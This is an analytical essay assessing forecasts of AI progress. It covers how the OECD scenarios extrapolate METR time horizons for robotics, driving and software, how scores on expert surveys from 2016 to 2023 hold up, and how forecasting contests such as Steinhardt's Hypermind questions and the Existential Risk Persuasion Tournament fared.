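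In the Progress Accelerates scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months, where d is the length of the first doubling in months. This total stays below 10d for any n. For simulated robotics the limit is 60 months, so the formula gives an infinite task length by early 2030. "Over a month" is therefore a sign that the formula has broken down rather than an estimate of what a robot arm could do.

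Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that the Progress Accelerates scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

The results are also sensitive to small differences in the measured trend. Computer use and simulated robotics both start from 1.8 minutes, but one doubles every four months and the other every six. After 64 months, computer use would be ahead by a factor of about 40. Rounding also affects the results. The software doubling time of "seven months" is 196 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), or about six and a half months. Using 196 days would lengthen the software task in Progress Continues from 24 days to about 40, above the OECD's one-month cap.

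### How METR measured robots and cars

The extrapolations for simulated robotics and driving start from measurements that are much weaker than those for software. METR ran no new experiments for its 2025 comparison of fields. It took nine existing tests, together with published scores for AI systems, and estimated time horizons from them with this model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a test's organisers published only an overall score, METR set β to about 0.6, its average for software, and found the horizon that would produce that score.

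The robotics test, RLBench, uses a simulated robot arm. METR had no timings of people doing the 18 RLBench tasks, so it used the length of the demonstrations that came with them. It still wanted success rates for individual tasks to test how strongly length predicts difficulty. METR cautioned that the result of any single test is fairly noisy, and noted that many of the horizons lay outside the range of task lengths in the tests.

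A simulated arm also avoids much of what makes robotics hard. In the Progress Slows scenario, AI can do long and complex physical tasks in simulation but struggles to repeat them in the real world. As the OECD team recognised, AI could therefore complete hour-long tasks in simulation while robots still rarely work outside warehouses.

Few people would want a robot that fails half the time. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that horizons for 80% success are five to ten times shorter than those for 50%. In METR's model, with β at 0.6, raising p from 50% to 80% also makes the horizon about five times shorter. Applying the OECD's range shortens the one-hour figure for simulated robotics to 6 to 12 minutes and the two-day figure to roughly 5 to 10 hours. Even 80% success would be poor for a robot that handles glasses, and worse for one that lifts patients.

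The driving figure is for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's human-supervised driver-assistance system. METR used data from owners and tracking apps on how far the cars went before the system disengaged. It converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so the 93-minute horizon corresponds to an average of about 134 minutes between disengagements.

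Tesla's system was probably not the most capable one on the road. METR thought Waymo was far ahead but lacked the data to include it. Since 2017, Waymo has claimed that its cars drive thousands of miles between interventions, though METR was unsure how to interpret the claim. As a rough estimate, 2,000 miles at 30 miles an hour is 67 hours of driving, which gives a 50% horizon of about 46 hours. In the OECD's fastest scenario, cars drive for one day in 2030. If Waymo's claim is even roughly comparable, the best driverless cars had passed that figure years before the OECD published it.

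The 20-month doubling time has the same weakness, because it describes the progress of one company's product, Tesla's. It may be right for driverless cars in general, but it isn't enough to tell how fast embodied AI is improving.

### Whether robots will keep their place behind software

The four main scenarios differ mostly in how fast AI improves overall. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the relative rates at which different abilities improve will stay roughly the same, so robots can advance quickly only if everything else does too. In all four scenarios, robots end up one level below vision, as they were in late 2024.

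The current relative rates of progress are hard to estimate because the team had only one set of indicator ratings, and calculating a rate requires at least two. The team judged from the wider literature that physical skills were improving more slowly than cognitive ones, and its scenario ratings reflect this. Problem solving and robotic intelligence both start at level 2, but in the Progress Continues scenario, problem solving rises two levels and robotic intelligence rises one.

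Measured by task length, however, simulated robotics was improving slightly faster than software, with a doubling time of six months rather than seven. Its tasks were 76 times shorter, a gap of just over six doublings, or about three years at its own pace. In the Progress Continues scenario, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 12 by 2030. Some of this narrowing is an artefact, because the robotics calculation appears to start several months earlier than the software one. Driving, the one real physical task on the list, had by far the slowest growth.

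METR had good data on too few fields with short horizons to know whether they would catch up with the others or stagnate. The assumption of constant relative rates is a convenient midpoint between these possibilities, but neither METR's data nor the OECD's ratings give it much support.

Hobbs and colleagues recognise the problem and add variants in which some abilities diverge from the rest. Two of these concern robots.

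| Variant | Based on | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Robots | Progress Slows | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | Progress Continues | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the Simple Robots variant, language models improve slowly, but new methods give robots some of the flexibility that language models already have with text. Robots can then carry out multi-step tasks even when the lighting, weather, clutter or types of object change. In Digital-Only AI, software continues to improve quickly but robots stay at level 2. The UK's 2026 scenarios largely leave out this combination.

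The interviewees expected fast progress in multimodality and slow progress in robotics, which makes it quite plausible that vision could reach level 4 or 5 while robots stay at level 2. No scenario or variant has these ratings, so officials who want to prepare for that future would have to write their own scenario. When the team held robots back in Digital-Only AI, it also held vision back, because interpreting a cluttered, changing scene is hard for some of the same reasons as acting in one. But a model could become much better at understanding scenes and still have no reliable way to control a hand.

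### The first check against events

The Progress Stalls scenario has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, but AI had already passed that level when the OECD published the scenarios on 3 February 2026. METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its list of time horizons on 19 December 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes.

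The software figures in the faster scenarios were also too low for the first year. Starting from 137 minutes in October 2025, the OECD's formulas give these horizons for November 2026:

| Scenario | Software horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|
| Progress Slows | 7.4 hours |
| Progress Continues | 8.3 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 8.8 hours |

That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, about three times as long as the highest of these. METR used a new, harder set of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is large. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach the two-day tasks of the Progress Slows scenario in early 2027, more than three years ahead of the scenario.

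One reason is that the team extrapolated the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months. In July 2025, before the team stopped collecting evidence, METR reported that software horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The team could defensibly have read "current trends" as this faster rate and used it for Progress Continues, which would have put software tasks well above the one-month cap by 2030.

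These results count against the OECD's low estimate for software, but they don't rule out a stall in everything else. In a variant of Progress Stalls called AI as a Narrow Tool, AI gets better at coding and mathematics, but the skills don't spread to other work. Some of METR's November findings fit a milder version of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

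Software results are a less reliable guide to progress in robots than to progress in other desk work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers automatically, so developers can train a model by letting it try repeatedly and rewarding success. Hobbs and colleagues expected the fastest progress in this kind of work. They attributed the slow progress of robots partly to a lack of good data and partly to robots' failures in unfamiliar surroundings. Learning to fix large programs does not give a model any experience of handling physical objects.

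Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude even between tasks done on a computer. In its example, a test of simple computer use, people typically needed about 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

The proper check would be to measure the robotics series itself again. For December 2026, the formulas give a simulated-robotics horizon that stays below 4 minutes in Progress Stalls and reaches about 12 minutes in Progress Slows, 20 in Progress Continues and 31 in Progress Accelerates. A test with longer tasks than RLBench's, and with timings from people, could already distinguish a stall from the other three scenarios.

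### Why agreement with the UK scenarios is weak evidence

The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science describe robots in 2030 in very similar terms. In the OECD's fastest scenario, robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The UK's version uses almost the same words. Their descriptions of robots if progress continues at its present rate are also similar.

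The OECD's Progress Slows scenario resembles the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn on more than robots. In Progress Slows, AI deals with people or services on the user's behalf, maintains a more coherent persona and develops "a basic understanding of people". Slow Burn makes the same points about personas and dealing with services, and uses the same phrase about understanding people.

Someone who saw two official bodies reach the same conclusion might reasonably become more confident in it. But Hobbs himself advised the UK team, and the two teams had other people, sources and data in common:

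- The UK's AI Security Institute worked with the Government Office for Science on its scenarios, and the OECD team interviewed Sandbrink, who leads a team at the institute.
- The UK was one of the countries whose delegations commented on the OECD paper.
- Both teams used METR's time horizons.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of AI capabilities and risks that Bengio chairs, is a further link between them. Five members of its writing team contributed to the OECD paper, and the OECD team interviewed Bengio. The OECD paper then contributed to the Safety Report, which the Government Office for Science cites in its report. Some of the same judgements therefore recur across the three documents.

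Suppose two teams estimate the year when robots will work in ordinary homes, and each estimate has an error variance of σ². If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of the two estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the variance. If ρ were 0.8, averaging would reduce the variance by only 10%, so the second estimate would add little. Nobody has measured ρ for these scenarios, but with so many shared sources it is unlikely to be near zero.

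The shared view of robots could still be correct. Both teams consulted many other people, and experts may agree because the evidence supports their view. But the agreement should count for about as much as one careful report that a second group of officials read and found reasonable.

The differences between the two sets are more informative, since the UK team must have departed from the OECD's text on purpose or relied on other advice. It dropped the possibility of a complete stall and was more pessimistic about robots if progress slows. In that case, the Government Office for Science limits robots to specific, repetitive tasks that need little adaptability, while Hobbs and colleagues describe robots taking on increasingly complex and changing work inside laboratories and warehouses.

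## The view that expert surveys have been about right

Surveys of AI researchers, unlike the British and OECD scenarios, include dates and probabilities, so their accuracy can be measured. The best known are the Expert Surveys on Progress in AI of 2016, 2022 and 2023, in which published researchers estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The 2016 respondents expected about nine of 32 tasks to be feasible by early 2023, and by one count ten were. People who trust expert surveys usually start from that result.

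### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Most of those who replied worked at universities. The team gave each respondent only some of the questions, so 24 to 52 people answered for each milestone.

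The team had reasons to hope for useful answers. Nobody can predict individual breakthroughs well, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular, and AI's scores in games and computer vision had also followed trends. The average of many people's predictions also tends to be more accurate than the prediction of one person picked at random. But the team also cited a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

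Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, whether the survey asked them for years or for probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Levermore used a simpler figure, the median of the raw answers from people who had named years.

The method used to summarize the answers can change the forecast a good deal. For beating professional game testers at every Atari game, the averaged curves give 8.8 years and the raw answers give 10. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, instead took the median of the numbers that define each person's curve. For the same 2016 answers, this put the 50% date in late 2033, more than 17 years after the survey.

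The first two methods give roughly the same results for most of the milestones about sight, speech and robots. All figures in this table are years after mid-2016, and the verdicts are Levermore's.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50%, averaged curves | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a new object in real scenes after one labelled picture | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | 9.4 | No |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a very different angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.6 | Yes |
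| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 5 | 10 | 20 | 7.8 | Yes |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 | 9.0 | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | 5.6 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 5 | 10 | 15 | 8.4 | No |
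| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.8 | No |

Levermore's label for the second task, generating a video from a photograph, is looser than the wording the respondents saw. Another vision task, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, had a median forecast of 4.5 years, and he counted it as met.

Far fewer than 352 experts made these forecasts. According to the tables that Zhang and colleagues published, 14 people gave the raw answers behind the laundry median and 13 gave those behind the LEGO median. The middle half of the laundry answers ranged from 3 to about 9 years, and one respondent said 100.

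### How the forecasts had done by 2023

Levermore went through all 32 milestones in February 2023 and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. He then moved every date by the same factor and scored the forecasts again to see whether the researchers had been too hopeful or too cautious overall.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
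| As given in 2016 | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

(For the first row, his summary gives 0.26 and his detailed list 0.27.)

The forecasts as given scored better than every alternative. If the researchers had been systematically too early or too late, moving the dates one way should have improved the score, but it didn't. The shuffled version's poor score suggests that they also knew something about which tasks would come first. Levermore concluded that readers who doubted the experts should trust them slightly more, and should be warier of anyone whose dates differ from the experts' by more than a factor of 1.5.

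Scott Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, reached much the same verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. He compared each milestone with its median date and found that the experts had been too early on six and too late on six, which he called "just right". Only one outcome fell outside the experts' range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. Alexander was especially struck by the high-school history essay, which the 2016 respondents had expected AI to be able to write in 2023 and which ChatGPT could write by then.

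This second opinion adds less than it seems to, because both men graded the same answers and disagreed on only one of the 32 milestones, the essay.

Zhang and colleagues separately checked the forecasts at the start of 2022. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.9 milestones to be met by then. Two had been met. An AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. The difference was well within what chance could explain, but they would have attributed any total from one to seven to chance, so the test could have detected only a large error.

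### Whether 0.21 is a good score

The experts' score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The base rate is a harder benchmark, and the experts barely beat it. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) happened, so a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, compared with the experts' 0.2125 before rounding.

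Nobody in 2016 knew that the figure would be 31%, but any constant forecast between 25% and 37% would have scored below 0.22. The experts' forecasts imply an average chance of about 29%, and they would have scored practically as well by giving that average for every task, from laundry to theorem-proving. So the survey was right about the overall pace of progress, but its detail about particular tasks added almost nothing to the score.

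The shuffled dates scored much worse, partly because shuffling keeps the few confident forecasts but attaches them to the wrong tasks, which makes it a harsher comparison than a constant answer. Levermore also tried only one shuffle, and it was an unlucky one. The average score over every possible shuffle is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would match or beat the experts. This is weak evidence that the experts could tell early tasks from late ones.

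The gap between the real forecasts and those with moved dates also shrinks when the probabilities are interpolated instead of rounded down. The real forecasts then score about 0.22, compared with 0.23 when every date is 1.5 times later and 0.25 when every date is 1.5 times sooner. Lower scores are better, so the real dates still do best, but the differences are small enough that the experts could have been somewhat too optimistic or too pessimistic.

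### One judge's verdicts

The experts gave 24 of the 32 milestones a 10% chance or less of being met by February 2023. Six of those had been met: the video, the transcription, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open-ended question, and explaining a computer's moves in a game. These six account for over 70% of the total penalty. Changing the verdict on one such milestone changes the score by 0.025, because a "yes" adds 0.81 to the total penalty, a "no" adds 0.01, and the total is divided by 32.

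The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) gave the forecasts a score of 0.19. Two days later, Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, winning at StarCraft and explaining game moves, and the score rose to 0.21. He still counted ten successes.

Alexander counts the history essay as achieved and Zhang and colleagues count the Atari games, while Levermore counts neither. Changing both to "yes" gives his method a score of 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Interpolating the probabilities lowers this to about 0.25. Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met, described his post as quick work, and noted that he could only count what laboratories had made public.

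The standard of proof probably matters more than any single verdict, because a strict judge will tend to find the experts' forecasts too early, while a lenient one will find them about right or too late. Zhang and colleagues required a public achievement, and remarked that nobody seemed to have tested the latest language models on the exact tasks in the survey, such as reading aloud or writing the essay. They found that two milestones had been met where the experts had expected four. A year later, Levermore found ten where the experts had expected nine. ChatGPT was released between the two counts, but according to Alexander, some of the milestones on Levermore's list, the video and the Python code, had already been met in 2021.

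### Errors that cancelled out

Large errors in opposite directions offset each other in the total of nine or ten. The next table adds up the experts' probabilities for each kind of task, interpolated to the date Levermore used, and compares the sums with his verdicts.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Expected to be met | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and code, including translation | 10 | 2.6 | 5 |
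| Sight and speech | 5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Other (mathematics, songs, phone banking and so on) | 7 | 1.1 | 1 |

AI had about twice as many successes as the experts expected in text, code, vision and speech combined, but fewer than a third as many as they expected in games. Levermore also found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than forecast, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly.

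The table covers few tasks, and it proves very little about the robot forecasts, which had not been tested much by 2023. If the three robot tasks were independent, the experts' own probabilities gave a 37% chance that none of them would have happened yet. But the table does undermine the use planners would most like to make of the survey, which is to predict when AI will be able to do a particular task. Even if the forecasts were good on average, they would have led an official to expect speech transcription later than it came and the StarCraft milestone sooner.

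The makeup of the panel may explain part of this. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that authors at machine-learning conferences don't represent AI as a whole, and suggested that later surveys include robotics. They were somewhat reassured by a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which roboticists and other AI experts gave nearly the same date for human-level AI. But they pointed out that groups of experts might still differ on other questions. They may well differ on when robots will be able to fold laundry.

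### The same tasks in later surveys

If the researchers understood how fast AI was moving, their predicted dates should have stayed roughly the same in later surveys or changed in response to events. Three later surveys repeated many of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey in late 2019 and used the forecasts of 296 researchers. They asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is a higher bar than being feasible. Even so, their dates were earlier than the previous survey's for 13 of the 18 milestones that both covered. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. For two new physical tasks, the median forecasts were 5.5 years for a robot that assembles an IKEA chair faster than a typical person, and ten years for a car that drives more safely and efficiently than the median driver in a wide range of conditions.

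The 2022 survey returned to the 2016 wording and got about 740 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third edition, from October 2023, which surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues and collected about 250 estimates for each task. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as before.

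The following table gives the median dates for the milestones about sight, speech and robots. The last column shows how much closer the typical 50% forecast came between 2022 and 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2022 survey | Change by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object after one picture | 2024 | 2029 | 2027 | 1.2 years closer |
| Video from a new angle | 2026 | Not asked | 2027 | 1.9 years closer |
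| Transcribe speech | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 | 2.7 years closer |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2022 | 2027 | 1.9 years closer |
| Fold laundry | Late 2021 | 2029 | 2027 | 0.7 years closer |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2028 | 2027 | 0.4 years further away |
| Win a 5 km race | 2026 | Not asked | 2032 | 3.5 years closer |

The 2019 respondents forecast speech earlier and laundry much later than the 2016 respondents had. Both changes were in the right direction, since the 2016 forecasts turned out to be too late for speech and too early for laundry. This counts in the 2019 respondents' favour, although only 19 people gave a laundry forecast, and the higher bar for that task would have made the forecast later anyway. The 2019 LEGO question allowed specialised hardware, which makes the task easier. The 2022 respondents then moved the speech forecast later again.

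In the last column, only the changes for video, transcription and the race are so large that chance alone would rarely produce them. With dozens of questions tested, some of those three could still be due to chance. The forecasts for laundry and LEGO showed no detectable change over a year that included the release of GPT-4.

### Forecasts of things that had already happened

Alexander withdrew much of his praise mainly because of the 2022 dates. By June 2023 he counted nine milestones that had arrived before the 2022 median, and none that had arrived on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early.

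AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey began. Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander judges that AI could sort unfamiliar images and write simple Python code by 2021, but the respondents expected both in 2025. The organisers kept such questions so that they would be the same across surveys.

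Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as a harder one. Alexander considered this and looked for milestones that were still unmet in the summer of 2022. The judges he relied on ruled that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five of them. The experts' median forecasts for those five were four, five, five, nine and ten years.

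His count is, if anything, too favorable to the experts on multimodal tasks. His table for 2016 dates the video milestone to 2021 and transcription to 2022, but his table for 2022 marks both as not yet achieved. If both had already been achieved, the experts in 2022 predicted that two more finished tasks were still five years away.

Part of the case against the 2022 survey, however, comes from when its forecasts were checked. Its earliest median date was 2024, so by June 2023 a milestone could be early but none could yet be late. The low probabilities are harder to defend. If 32 tasks each have less than a 10% chance of happening within a year, we would expect about three to happen at most, and eight did. One model accounted for five of the eight, so this is closer to one big surprise than to eight separate ones, but it still surprised people who worked in the field.

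### Round numbers

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If they take "hard, but people are making progress" to mean ten years, they will answer ten years whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, about half the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. Among the robot tasks, the date for the race moved six years later and the date for laundry 5.5, so both were about as far off in 2022 as they had been in 2016. The LEGO date moved by only one year.

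The raw medians fit this idea. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years. When half the tasks on a list have the same date, the list is little help in predicting which will come first, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the 2022 respondents expected and the actual order.

On this account, the success of the 2016 survey was partly luck. A habit of answering "five to ten years" works well when progress takes that long, and fails once progress speeds up. This can't be the full explanation, because the halving from ten years to five shows that respondents did react to events, though too little. They reacted again in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 dates had moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the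 expected wait for the average task had shortened by about two years. The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues, who organised the surveys, wrote in the 2023 edition that there were signs the experts were not accurate across the range of questions, since their answers differed widely and changed with the wording. They argued for using the results alongside other sources, such as hardware trends and the views of skilled forecasters. This is a much weaker claim than saying the surveys have been about right, and it is easier to accept.

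### Where the 2016 forecasts stand in late 2026

Levermore expected another five years to roughly double the evidence, and most of that evidence has already come in. By mid-2026, 28 of the 32 median forecast dates had passed, compared with eight when he scored the forecasts. A good score would mean more now than it did in 2023, but it would require new judgments on most of the list.

The clearest change is in mathematics. The averaged 2016 forecasts put top-level theorem-proving 43 years away and matching the best students in the Putnam competition 34 years away. The 2023 respondents gave 22 years for the theorems and 27 for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. In December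 an Anthropic model settled another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, as reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). The theorem milestone also requires AI to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely, so on a strict reading it may not have been met. The open-problem milestone was met about 24 years before its median forecast, and the Putnam milestone is very likely within reach.

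The later evidence is less clear for robots. The 2016 median date for the laundry milestone passed in late 2021, and the median dates for the LEGO and race milestones, taken from the raw answers, passed in mid-2026. People still disagree about whether any machine has met the laundry or race milestone as worded.

The total may well be about right again. The 2016 probabilities add up to about 18 milestones feasible by mid-2026. Levermore's ten, the history essay and the two mathematics milestones make 13, and the Atari games would make 14. Four more would then be needed from a list that includes translation, phone banking, reading aloud and a convincing imitation of a Taylor Swift song, which seems fairly likely given the progress of language and audio models since 2023. But even if the total reaches 18, it will include a mathematics milestone whose forecast was wrong by decades.

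## The view that experts expect digital and multimodal progress too late

The error about mathematics in the 2016 survey was one of many in the same direction. People who think experts expect digital progress too late rely mainly on forecasting contests held since 2021. The contests ask narrower questions than surveys of researchers, often about exact scores on published tests a year or two ahead, and most pay forecasters for accuracy. AI usually did better than the forecasts on text and mathematics, sometimes by a very wide margin. The contests cover images and video much less, and the forecasts for those were mostly closer to the actual results.

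### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters compete for prize money. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard tests) by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the benchmarks use text. MATH consists of competition problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two are visual. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model misclassify them.

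In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of predictions to fall due with the results. The last column below adds the best model's number of wrong answers relative to the number the forecast implied.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Gap in points | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 43% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 24% fewer |
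| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 9% fewer |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 13% more |

The two visual forecasts missed slightly, in opposite directions. Both visual results fell within the ranges that the forecasters had thought 90% likely, though near the edges, while both text results fell outside their ranges. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have two or more results outside its 90% ranges about 5% of the time.

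Steinhardt counts the video and text tests as measures of capability and adversarial CIFAR-10 as a measure of robustness. In this grouping, all three capabilities advanced faster than forecast, while robustness, a safety property, advanced more slowly. The grouping is reasonable, but it leaves only one video test, with an error of 2.3 points, as evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in vision.

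A coincidence of timing exaggerated the error on MATH. Google released Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. The best earlier score was about 7%, so if Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low. In 2021 the forecasters expected 21% in June 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 figure three years early, and by June 2023 the best score was 69.6%.

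### Whether the forecasters were careless

The prizes gave forecasters little reason to work hard. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could give. Eli Lifland, one of the contest's forecasters, commented under Steinhardt's post that without the limit, there was perhaps a 40% chance his range would have included the MMLU result. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

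Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The group used software with no such limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so Samotsvety had given AI only about a one-in-four chance of doing better within roughly five years.

Most machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 by how high the Hypermind forecasts were, even though he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. But few researchers had written down numerical forecasts, so this impression can't be scored.

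Another reader of the post suggested that the forecasters could have looked up how fast scores usually rise after a benchmark first appears. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year, almost exactly as on MATH. Very few models had been tested on MATH by 2021, so a score of 6.9% gave little information about how hard it would be for a model built with more care. The reader chose LAMBADA already knowing the MATH results, and scores on other benchmarks may have risen more slowly. Still, a forecaster who had checked several benchmarks would probably have given a much wider range.

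### The follow-up in 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, did about as well.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far off on MMLU. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low because combining two existing models would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters had another month to revise, but OpenAI's GPT-4 still scored far outside their range.

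Steinhardt's check of his own reasoning suggests one way that forecasts come out too low. He had listed specific ways MATH scores could improve and assumed that only some would work. Most of them did, and he had left out another, that bigger models would also learn from more data. An error in the other direction offset these mistakes, since the winning model had less extra training on mathematics than Minerva. A forecaster who adds up only the improvements she can name, and discounts each of them, will tend to expect progress too late whenever a field is finding new ones.

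*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, draws the stronger conclusion from these two rounds that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. The claim about superforecasters has good support, but the claim about researchers is doubtful. The researchers' record in the first year consists mostly of hallway remarks, and Steinhardt's own success in the second year rests on two forecasts. He suspected that researchers do better when they have to write down a number and can win something, which would make them appear to have improved even if they had learned nothing.

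The 2023 follow-up leaves out both visual benchmarks, so the evidence of a continuing error comes from text alone.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, compared experts and superforecasters directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran it over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and the forecasts closed on 31 October. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The experts came from several fields, including climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, so fewer than 89 of them specialised in AI.

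By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The most surprising was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier penalties are:

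Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Both Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible score, and far above the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. The two groups' scores are similar, although a chance of one in 12 might lead an official to make plans and a chance of one in 43 probably wouldn't.

One unlikely event is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since a forecaster who gives many events a 2% chance should expect a few of them to happen. But both groups also gave low probabilities to the results on three other tests. One of them, QuALITY, is a set of questions about long passages of text.

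| Test | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
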